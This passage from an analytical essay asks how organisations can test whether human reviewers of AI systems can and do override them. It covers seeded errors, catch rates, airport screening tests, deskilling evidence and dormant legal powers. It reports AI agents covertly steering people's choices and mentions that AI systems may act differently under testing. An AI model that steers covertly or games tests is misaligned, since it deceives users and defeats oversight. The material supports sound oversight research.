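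High agreement can also come from steering. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advised people on research decisions while covertly favoring an assigned option. People chose that option 86 percent of the time. The researchers knew about the steering because they had arranged it, but a log of the choices would have looked the same as one produced by good advice.

### Recording reasons

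Lumbroso thinks a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, but that nobody else can find out what the approval was based on. He therefore proposes recording every consequential choice with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. For a loan, the reviewer might write that she approved the decision because the applicant's income was documented, and that she would have rejected it otherwise.

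His example of what goes wrong without such a record is felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a risk score for each offender. A study found that judges' use of discretion differed by race among offenders with the same score. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern was found only when researchers analyzed many cases together. Unlike the loan reviewer, the judges were using their power, but the record still didn't show what they were using it for.

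Lumbroso admits that people and AI systems can make up a condition as easily as they can make up a reason. But a check can expose a false condition only if one was stated. He uses examples from projects he worked on to illustrate the practice, not as evidence that it produces better decisions.

The proposal would make the reviewer's ten thousand approvals more useful. If she says that she rejects loans without documented income, the bank can search the files she approved. If it finds forty without proof of income, it will know that she doesn't apply her rule, even though it has no overrides to examine. If it finds none, her rule has never applied, and the bank can only learn whether she would follow it by waiting for such a file or giving her one.

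## Tests that probe an unused override

The bank can invent a loan application without proof of income and put it among the reviewer's files, instead of waiting for a real one. A mistake that someone deliberately places among real cases is a *seeded error*. The share of errors that reviewers notice is their *catch rate*.

The bank can seed errors to give the reviewer a reason to reject something, then see what happens. The results can supply the data that Dahl's formula needs and that ten thousand approvals did not provide.

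Planted errors can also be used to estimate the software's error rate separately from the share of errors that people correct, which an override rate alone can't do. Staff in Poland's employment offices changed 0.58 percent of the software's results. If the offices had planted wrong results and staff had corrected a fifth of them, the implied error rate would have been 0.0058 / 0.2, or about 2.9 percent. This assumes that the planted errors resembled the real ones and that staff never changed a correct result.

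### The steps of an override

The earlier calculation of how many bad decisions the reviewer stops counted noticing a mistake as one step, but it involves two. She has to notice something odd in the file, such as an income that is high for the applicant's job, and then work out whether the loan decision is wrong, since the applicant may just have had a good year. She must then choose to reject the decision, and the bank's software and staff have to carry out the rejection before the money goes out.

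Suppose that she notices something odd in 75 percent of the bad files and judges 80 percent of those correctly, so that she recognizes 60 percent of the bad decisions. She rejects half of the ones she recognizes, and the bank carries out 95 percent of her rejections in time. The share of bad decisions that she stops is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.285,

or 28.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a bank could test only the last step, report a 95 percent success rate to its regulator, and still let through seven bad loans in ten.

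Each number has to be a share of the cases that passed the previous step, which is easy to get wrong if different teams test different steps. Suppose half of the bad decisions are blatant and half are subtle. The reviewer recognizes all of the blatant ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Once convinced that a decision is bad, she rejects it 80 percent of the time if it is blatant and 20 percent of the time if it is subtle, because subtle mistakes are harder to explain to her manager. The averages are 60 percent and 50 percent, as before. But most of the mistakes she recognizes are blatant, and she usually rejects those, so she rejects 42 percent of all bad decisions, not the 30 percent you would get by multiplying the averages. After the last step, the bank stops about 40 percent of the bad decisions.

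A test that sends bad loans through the whole process would get this right without anyone sorting the mistakes into kinds. The bank would still need to test each step separately to find out where the failures were.

Reviewers can fail to notice evidence of a defect, or notice it and misjudge it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong with no visible failure. The study tracked where people looked, how confident they felt, and how well they did. People often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the defect, while others had evidence of it and misread it. Telling reviewers to look harder might help the first group, but probably not the second. Because reviewers can be confident and wrong, a bank can't replace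 a test by asking them how sure they are.

The last step includes a deadline. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a request for human approval can come after the decision that mattered. Pistillo and colleagues propose timing the intervals from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In the incident at OpenAI, responding to the flag instantly would have saved only 3 of the 168 minutes before the shutdown, so the company had more to gain from examining what happened after the review began.

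### Four kinds of test

The bank could use four kinds of test, which measure different things.

| Test | What the bank does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | Tells the reviewer that some of today's files are bad and asks her to reject them | Her ability to find and reject bad loans |
| Unannounced seeded error | Puts a bad loan among her ordinary files without telling her | What happens on an ordinary day |
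| Live stop test | Has someone reject a loan, then checks whether the payment stops and how long it takes | Whether the mechanism behind her power works |
| Changed instruction | Changes which loans it wants rejected, then checks whether its lending changes | Whether outcomes follow what people want |

An announced drill removes most of the reasons for not trying. The reviewer who approves files out of habit has been reminded to check them, and the one who fears her manager knows that this time he wants rejections. Both might do well, which would show the bank that they have a power they don't use. A reviewer who tries and still misses the bad loans probably can't find them. One drill shows only what she can do that morning, which Morriss calls her ableness. The bank would need several drills, on different days and with different kinds of files, to establish an ability.

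An unannounced seeded error measures a loan reviewer's power together with how likely she is to use it, so it gives the forecast an applicant would care about. A low catch rate alone doesn't show that she is unable to do better. If she catches 90 percent of bad loans in drills and 10 percent on ordinary days, the bank should look at her workload and incentives. If she catches 10 percent in both, she needs training or better information, or the bank needs someone else in the job.

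Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, makes a similar comparison with an AI system as the reviewer. She gave ChatGPT one correct version of the results of a chemistry experiment and five versions that each contained a deliberate mistake. When she asked neutrally for an evaluation, it found three of the five mistakes. When she then said that her teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, it found the other two. It was evidently able to find them, though it's hard to know whether the hint helped or just the second look. In one of those two cases, it recognized that the scale of the experiment was wrong but kept a conclusion that no longer followed at the corrected scale. This matters for overrides that replace a decision rather than just stop it, because a reviewer may know that a loan decision is wrong and still replace it with another wrong one.

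A live stop test needs no judgment from the reviewer. Someone can enter a dummy application, reject it and see whether the money moves, much as Qin and colleagues tested their robot's approval gate without any people. But if the rejection depends on staff, a dummy may make the override look more reliable than it is. Clerks might cancel a payment to an applicant they have never heard of, yet push through a rejected payment to the manager's best customer. The people who carry out the rejection should therefore not be able to tell that it is a test.

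The fourth test matters because a reviewer could catch every seeded error by following a checklist that nobody can change. Suppose the bank's directors decide to stop lending to people whose debts exceed four times their income, and tell the reviewer. If the bank keeps making these loans, the directors don't control the lending, however good she is at spotting forged payslips.

The bank also has to rule out the possibility that the change would have happened anyway. Like Abizadeh's business owner who can't move, the directors might get what they want only because others want it too, for example because the software's supplier tightened its own limits that month. To check, the bank could apply the new instruction to a random half of the files. If it granted 80 percent of these loans under the old instruction and 10 percent under the new one, the difference of 0.7 would be a version of Dahl's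 M with the instruction as the act. Running this test on a change the bank already plans to make would be fairer to applicants.

### Experts who disagreed with the machine

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, built an AI system that scores teaching videos and measured how well experts noticed errors planted in its scores. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without the AI, from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not about the planted errors.

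The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 valid planted errors, if we count clear disagreement with the AI's score as a catch. They also disagreed with 10 percent of its correct outputs. They were better at catching large errors:

| Distance of the planted score from the AI's own | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Yet they revised few of their own ratings, whether the output was wrong (21 percent) or right (17 percent). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their ratings. I think these experts differ from the reviewer who recognizes a bad loan and lets it through, because they had already rated the videos themselves. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to revise, and she overrides the AI by keeping her own rating. The harmful revisions were those that moved toward a planted score,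 which made up 17 percent of revisions on the wrong outputs, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

So the study gives us evidence about noticing and judging, but little about deciding to act. The loan reviewer is in the opposite position, since the AI's decision stands if she does nothing. The bank could copy the experiment and have her record a decision before she sees the system's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment because people who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it. If the bank also let her decision stand unless she changed it, her inertia would no longer favor the software. But she would have to work through every file herself, and the bank presumably bought the software to avoid that.

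The 10 percent of false alarms may be a bigger problem than the missed errors. Suppose a reviewer as accurate as the experts checked ten thousand loan decisions, ten of them wrong. She would object to about four of the wrong decisions and about a thousand of the sound ones. Her manager would probably stop taking her objections seriously, because nearly all of them would be mistaken. A test that plants errors but doesn't count false alarms can't detect this problem, and someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Lavinda's protocol includes a correct version of each case for this reason.

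The study was small, and one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the correct scores. But the experts did about the same at telling wrong outputs from right ones when the researchers used the experts' own ratings as the standard instead. Rating videos for a study also differs from doing one's job. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled experiments with fairly artificial checking tasks.

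### False weapons at airports

American airports have long tested people whose job is to look for rare and dangerous things. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did this in the 2010s. In an announced annual review, screeners examined X-ray images on a computer away from the checkpoint and showed that they could search a bag or a passenger. From 2015, they could try the practical tasks twice before the attempt that counted.

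The unannounced tests took two forms. Software inserted pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and a screener who spotted too few of them in a month had to take more training. Testers also carried forbidden items through the checkpoints, about 6,500 times a year. A screener who missed one of these items had to stop doing that part of the job until they had completed further training.

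These programs could have allowed an unusually good comparison between what the same people can do when they expect a test and what they do on an ordinary day, but outsiders can't make it because the government keeps the detection scores secret. GAO reported, however, that the covert tests weren't covert enough. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run them at 40 airports where local staff had been running them, and screeners performed worse on the contractor's tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. Some local tests had apparently become more like announced drills, so the agency had been overestimating how well its screeners did on an ordinary day. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones narrowed in later rounds, after the agency discussed the results with airport directors.

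With projected images, there is no tester for screeners to recognize, but they could learn to recognize the images if the set never changed. The TSA did change the set, replacing images that almost everyone caught and reconsidering ones that people often missed. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because replacing easy images with difficult ones lowers scores even if the screeners are as good as before. The scores help identify who needs training, but they don't estimate how many real guns screeners would catch.

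In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports sent no results from the program to the national database. The TSA blamed new X-ray machines, on which it had switched off the false images because the software was incompatible. GAO recommended that the TSA make airports submit complete results, and has since recorded the recommendation as implemented.

Projecting a weapon onto an X-ray image tests only whether the screener spots it. In the spring of 2015, government inspectors tested more of the process by walking through checkpoints with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. At a U.S. congressional hearing that year, a speaker quoted the inspector general's conclusion that the failures lay in the technology, the procedures and human error. Neither the annual review nor the projected images could have revealed a faulty body scanner.

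### The Allegheny glitch

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally produced something like an unannounced test. From August 2016, a program showed workers at the county's child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, calculated from public records. The workers used the score, the caller's account and the records themselves to decide whether the county should investigate. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some scores were too low or too high.

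In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. The two rates would have been the same if workers had followed only the displayed score.

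The workers also seem to have chosen well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in the investigated calls whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent for other investigated calls in the same score range.

For calls with the highest scores for the risk that a child would be removed from home, the program displayed a label saying that an investigation was mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. Workers still sent only 66 percent of the labeled calls for investigation, and 57 percent of the calls labeled by mistake. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than the results for low scores, partly because the gap is smaller and partly because a call can deserve an investigation without deserving the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found little sign that workers corrected scores that were too high, except at the top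 of the scale.

We don't know whether anyone noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who read the records and formed her own view could have reached the right decision without thinking much about the score. The scores did influence the workers, since after the program arrived they investigated 71 percent of the calls that merited the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before. Whether they detected the fault or just knew the case well matters little to who controlled the outcome, because their decisions followed the facts more closely than the displayed scores did.

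De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers benefited from seeing the original records, which had correct values in place of the faulty ones, and from having learned to make these decisions before there was a score. A loan reviewer who sees only the system's output and its own summary of the case would have neither advantage. The result is good evidence that people can override a machine on an ordinary day, but these workers did so under favorable circumstances.

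Organizations can collect evidence of this kind routinely. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies record when people find each defect in a sample of AI-written work: during review, after review but before use, or once it is in use. Unlike seeded errors, these defects are real, so nobody has to guess what a realistic mistake looks like. But the record leaves out defects that nobody finds, so it will make reviewers look better than they are if users tend to miss the same kinds of defects.

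### Tests of reviewers at AI companies

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet run, or at least published, such a test of the people who review the work of AI agents inside the leading AI companies. Their organization, Apollo Research, had tested some of the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real records of what agents had done and measuring what the monitors missed. Anthropic said that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outsiders therefore have no figures on how well the reviewers judge what the monitors pass on to them.

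Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies deliberately plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), and measure the share that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Their precedents are airport screening and clinical laboratories, which US regulators require to analyze samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

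This is a sensible measure of the whole process, but a company should also report results for the monitors and the people separately. If monitors flag 90 percent of the flaws and people confirm 90 percent of those, 19 percent get through. The same share would get through if monitors flagged 81 percent and people confirmed them all. People read so little of what the agents do that almost every flaw they see will be one a monitor has flagged. To test the people separately, the company would have to put flaws directly into the queue they read. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week, people would need 12 weeks to read 59 test transcripts if one in ten were a test.

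Their other proposal concerns decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run or releasing a model. The company would give the people responsible some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many they override. Unlike a catch rate, this count includes the decision to act. But a company may make only a few such decisions a year, and the executives who make them will have heard of the test. The company could run drills instead, but these would measure what executives can do when they are looking for a flaw.

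AI systems may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If a reviewer catches every seeded error, the strength of the evidence depends on how many there were. Suppose her true catch rate is 95 percent and the errors are independent of one another. Her chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 59:

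0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

So if the bank plants 59 errors and she catches them all, it can be 95 percent confident that her catch rate is above 95 percent. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 95 percent or less would pass this test less than one time in twenty. The same calculation gives the numbers for other catch rates, and for a test that allows one miss:

| Catch rate the bank wants to establish | Seeded errors needed if she catches all | Seeded errors needed if she misses one |
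|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The bank has to choose a column before it starts. If it plants 59 errors and adds 34 more after she misses one, it has given her two chances to pass.

The test is also demanding, because a reviewer who catches 99 percent of errors has only a 55 percent chance of catching 59 in a row. The bank would therefore fail nearly half of such reviewers. Allowing one miss in 93 errors would raise their chance of passing to 76 percent.

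The calculation assumes that the files are independent. The bank would learn about as much from fifty-nine copies of one mistake, with different names on the files, as from one file. Zhu and Cai give the same formula for an AI agent that has to succeed several times in a row, and warn that correlated failures can make the agent less reliable than the formula predicts. EduPanel's 312 judgments also provide less evidence than 312 independent judgments would, because 12 experts judged the same 26 errors.

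To find out how many bad loans it would stop, the bank has to count a success only when a loan is stopped, because a reviewer could notice all 59 errors without rejecting any of the loans.

Planting 59 errors might also make the reviewer pay more attention, because her ten thousand decisions for the year would contain about 69 errors instead of about ten. The TSA used its false images partly to keep screeners alert in this way. The catch rate from such a test is a fair estimate for a bank that keeps planting errors at that rate, but it may be too high for one that tests its reviewers once and then stops.

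### Errors that the tests leave out

The 95 percent confidence applies only to errors like the ones the bank planted. Suppose such errors make up four-fifths of its system's mistakes, and the reviewer catches 95 percent of them. If she catches none of the others, her overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent.

The kinds of error that testers forget to plant may well be the hardest to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI review systems on them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Litvak says that nobody knows how well his planted errors match those in real papers, and human reviewers might do better than these systems. But a missing document would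 naturally be harder to notice than a false one, and a bank that planted only false figures would never find out whether its reviewer could notice a missing document.

Efforts to make a test fair can make it less representative. Dong and colleagues planted only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. This was reasonable, because otherwise they couldn't have said who was right. But one of the videos already contained a real error, a claim that DNA replicates during the first phase of meiosis, when it replicates before meiosis begins. The AI caught this error, but none of the 12 experts did when they rated the video alone, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge. The 44 percent catch rate therefore leaves out the kind of mistake that the experts were least able to find.

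A bank can reduce this problem by basing its seeded errors on mistakes it discovered late, for instance after customers complained or loans went bad. It should also include some omissions. But it still can't plant a kind of error that nobody at the bank has thought of.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. An invented applicant has no past, so a reviewer who searches for his employer or old addresses may find nothing and guess that the file is a test. Pistillo and colleagues think that tests of this kind probably overstate how much people catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The contractor's results at the airports fit this. Suspicion could also lead reviewers to ignore real fraud, because a reviewer who has seen several absurd test files may mistake a real fraud for another test and not report it.

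Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work of AI agents, but they warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. If the bank cut reviewers' pay for missing planted errors, reviewers might reject every file that looked slightly unusual. They would catch more of the errors, but self-employed applicants with irregular incomes would find it harder to borrow.

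Finally, a seeded error that the reviewer misses stays in the system. If she caught 44 percent, as the experts did, 33 of the 59 bad loans would go through. Some errors are too dangerous to plant. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomized trial of wrong scores on the child-welfare hotline would have been unethical, since a child could be hurt because a researcher had lowered a score. For less dangerous cases, the bank can use invented applicants, keep a list of the seeded files and remove them after the reviewer has decided but before any money moves. The removal has to be reliable, because an intruder can use a forgotten test backdoor as easily as a real one. Removing the files also means the bank never learns whether its staff would have carried out the reviewer's rejections. To find out, it would need to let a few rejected test loans continue to the payment office, with someone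 there ready to stop the money if the staff don't.

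## How unused powers are lost or kept

Even a well-designed test shows only what the loan reviewer can do around the time she takes it. If she passes in January and then approves files until December without reading them, she may no longer be able to spot a bad one. The strongest practical objection to treating power as a capacity is that people tend to lose powers they never use, so looking at who uses power might be a better way to find out who has it.

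The objection conflates two claims. The first is that using a power is part of having it, which is the exercise fallacy. The second is that using a power helps preserve it, which is a causal claim and doesn't support the first. If a skill fades over a year without use, the person must have had it, unused, for at least part of that year. The causal claim is also consistent with preserving a skill in other ways, such as practice in a simulator, and with powers fading at different speeds or not at all.

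### Endoscopists who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centers began using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that 19 doctors did *without* AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

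This is odd evidence for loss through disuse, because the doctors never stopped practicing. The centers switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to the software's help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have kept the ability but used less of it, and they might have done as well as ever in an announced drill.

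Osmani also pointed to the workload. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths whether or not they had ever used the AI. This explanation fits the result that, even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the earlier 28.4 percent, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same figures as a sign that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. A comparison with similar centers that never introduced the software would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study didn't include any such centers.

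A trial in Norway tested doctors after their AI software was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
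| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain nearly disappears once the analysis adjusts for which of them did the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But for the experienced doctors in their own trial, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

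*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one center that had AI in half of its examination rooms and found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of such software.

So the evidence that working with AI makes these doctors worse at finding growths is weak. It is also only partly relevant to the reviewer, because a doctor using the AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall, whereas a reviewer who approves files without reading them has stopped doing the task.

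### Pilots and plant operators

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then expect the same operators to take over when the automation fails. She argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

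Her paper is mostly argument, but research on pilots supports much of it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up well. Their memory for procedures, sense of the aircraft's position and ability to recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

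Casner and colleagues found the same split among 16 airline pilots who had flown highly automated aircraft for most of their careers. In a Boeing 747 simulator, with the automation off, most of the pilots could still control the plane. But none had kept up their practice in navigating by radio beacon, and only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum permitted altitude. The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots, then made instruments fail. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but diagnosed the problem in only 37. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

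Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost, though all of them reported thorough early training in radio navigation. The pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills. If so, attentive watching is a kind of practice, which would be good news for standby control. But careful pilots may just be better at both watching and navigating.

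Manual control also suffers to some extent. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is compatible with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, which can reveal a loss of precision even in pilots who would still land safely.

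People may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a group of pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew every maneuver below the standard for an airline transport certificate.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The colonoscopy studies don't support anything so general. But their warning about people who start out with AI and never learn the task seems harder to dispute. Bainbridge had noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and that their successors would not have the same skills. If the loan reviewer joined the bank after it bought the software, she may never have learned to assess loans herself.

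### Legal powers that lapse and return

A legal power can remain in the statute book even if nobody remembers how to use it. But it also depends on other people accepting it, much as a boss's power to fire someone depends on the personnel department. People may stop accepting a power that nobody has used for generations.

In 1708 Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, refused assent to a bill Parliament had passed about a militia in Scotland. No British monarch has refused assent since. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but a convention now bars the king from refusing it against his ministers' wishes. Conventions are rules of political practice that courts don't enforce but politicians treat as binding. If the king broke this one, he would start a constitutional crisis that he would almost certainly lose.

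Monarchs may have lost the power to refuse bills for some reason other than disuse. Over the same three centuries, they lost control of the government to ministers who answered to Parliament, which would explain both why they stopped refusing bills and why they could no longer do so in practice.

Canada's case is more disputed. Its constitution of 1867 lets the federal government disallow, or strike down, a provincial law. Dalwood (2024) counts 65 disallowances up to 1896, 31 more by 1920 and 16 more by 1943, when the government struck down an Alberta law against leasing land to "any enemy alien or Hutterite". There have been none since, and Dalwood reports a broad consensus among scholars that convention has made the power obsolete. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?* describes a disagreement over whether it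 has. Ross argues that a convention exists only if the people it restricts consider themselves bound, and no prime minister has declared the power obsolete. In 1975 Pierre Trudeau said he would use it only in "rare cases", which suggests he thought he still could. The legal scholar Richard Albert answers that the power has fallen into desuetude, meaning that it has lapsed through disuse.

Ross seems right that silence isn't the same as giving a power up, especially since the politicians who rewrote much of the constitution in 1982 left this one in. But the prime minister's opinion isn't the only one that matters. If the government disallowed a law tomorrow, the province's officials would have to stop enforcing it, and nobody knows whether they would. Even if they did, the government might lose its majority in the next election as a result. In that case it could disallow the law but couldn't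 also stay in office, just as the frightened reviewer can reject a loan but can't also keep her bonus.

In Australia, a dormant power still worked when it was used. Under the constitution, ministers hold office at the pleasure of the governor-general, who represents the monarch, but in the 74 years after federation no governor-general had dismissed a federal government. In 1975 the opposition blocked the budget in the Senate. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, and installed the leader of the opposition until an election could take place. Many Australians were furious, but officials treated the dismissal as valid, and Whitlam fought the election instead of trying to stay in office. It would have been wrong to infer from the federal record that governors-general had lost this power. A similar power had been used at state level, however,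 when the governor of New South Wales dismissed the premier in 1932.

A legal power can also recover from disuse, and faster than a skill can. Since 1982 Canadian legislatures have been able to invoke the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a law operate despite certain constitutional rights. In *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause* Albert placed it in a "constitutional purgatory" between illegitimacy and desuetude, and in 2018 he published a chapter called *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause—and How to Revive It*. *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* (Koshan, 2026) recounts how Alberta invoked the clause four times within a month in late 2025, in two statutes, one of which ended a teachers' strike. The Government of Alberta's *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada has since ruled for the clause's use, in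 a case where Alberta had intervened on that side. A member of parliament for the left-wing NDP urged the federal government to consider disallowing an Alberta law that relied on the clause, and insisted that the older power of disallowance "remains fully in force".

Trying to use such a power can affect whether it exists. If the provinces gave way to one disallowance, officials would have a recent example to follow, and if the provinces successfully defied it, the power would be lost. A pilot's landing only shows whether he already had the skill, but Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam also strengthened the power it revealed.

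### Powers that are weaker after use

Some powers last only until someone uses them. A blackmailer can threaten to publish a letter until she publishes it, and a family with $300,000 can buy any of several houses until it buys one. Having these powers must be different from using them, because otherwise these people would gain their power at the moment they lost it.

Using a political power often leaves less of it for later, because each use loses support. Suppose two governors can each lose up to 15 points of popularity before their own party abandons them, and each unpopular veto loses them 5 points. One governor has issued two such vetoes and the other none. The first can now issue one more and the second can issue three, but someone who counted past vetoes would call the first governor more powerful.

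Kerr suffered such consequences. Protesters followed him for the rest of his term, and he left office early, in 1977. Opposition can also force a government to reverse the act. *Alberta's use of the notwithstanding clause to force teachers back to work*, a statement by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, describes how Ontario invoked the clause against education workers in 2022 and backed down after resistance from unions and the public.

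The association, which opposes such uses, also warns that each one "normalizes" the clause. This is consistent with the story about Ontario, because a government can lose a lot of support by using the clause and still make the next government's use less shocking. Whether a power grows or shrinks with use depends largely on how people judge the results. The reviewer's manager would probably take her more seriously after she stopped three obviously bad loans, and less seriously after she stopped three hundred good ones.

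### How often to test a stop button

Safety engineers have long dealt with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a fire pump or a relief valve. Because it is idle, it can break without anyone noticing, so engineers test it at regular intervals and use a simple formula to estimate how often.

Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year and *T* the time between tests in years. If λ*T* is small, it is close to the chance that the equipment breaks between one test and the next. A failure is equally likely to happen early or late in the interval, so on average the equipment stays broken for half of it. The average unavailability, the share of the time when the equipment wouldn't work, is therefore about

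λ*T* / 2.

A stop button that fails unnoticed once every ten years on average would be out of order about 5 percent of the time if tested yearly, and about 0.4 percent if tested monthly. If it were never tested, there would be a 63 percent chance that it had broken within ten years.

Daily tests would not necessarily be better. If each test disables the button for an hour, daily testing alone makes it unavailable 4 percent of the time. When a test takes τ years, the interval between tests that minimizes the total time the button is unavailable is the square root of 2τ/λ, or about 17 days here.

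A test also has to cover everything that can break. Suppose the monthly test misses a tenth of the hidden failures, perhaps because it uses a dummy loan and never reaches the real payment system. Those failures occur at a rate of 0.01 a year and nobody finds them. Over ten years they make the button unavailable about 0.01 × 10 / 2 of the time, or 5 percent. The failures the test catches add about 0.4 percent, so the monthly test would give the bank slightly less protection than a complete test once a year.

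The formula assumes that the equipment either works or doesn't, that it fails at a constant rate, that the test reveals the failure, and that a repair makes it as good as new. These assumptions are reasonable for a switch, a cable or a piece of software, although an update can break software on a particular day. They fit a person's skill badly. The reviewer gradually gets worse at catching bad loans, and at different speeds for different parts of the job. Recent use doesn't change a switch's chance of failing today, but a pilot who flew yesterday is probably better than one who last flew a month ago. Testing a person also gives her practice, so the test changes the skill it measures. If she fails, the bank can't restore her skill the same day.

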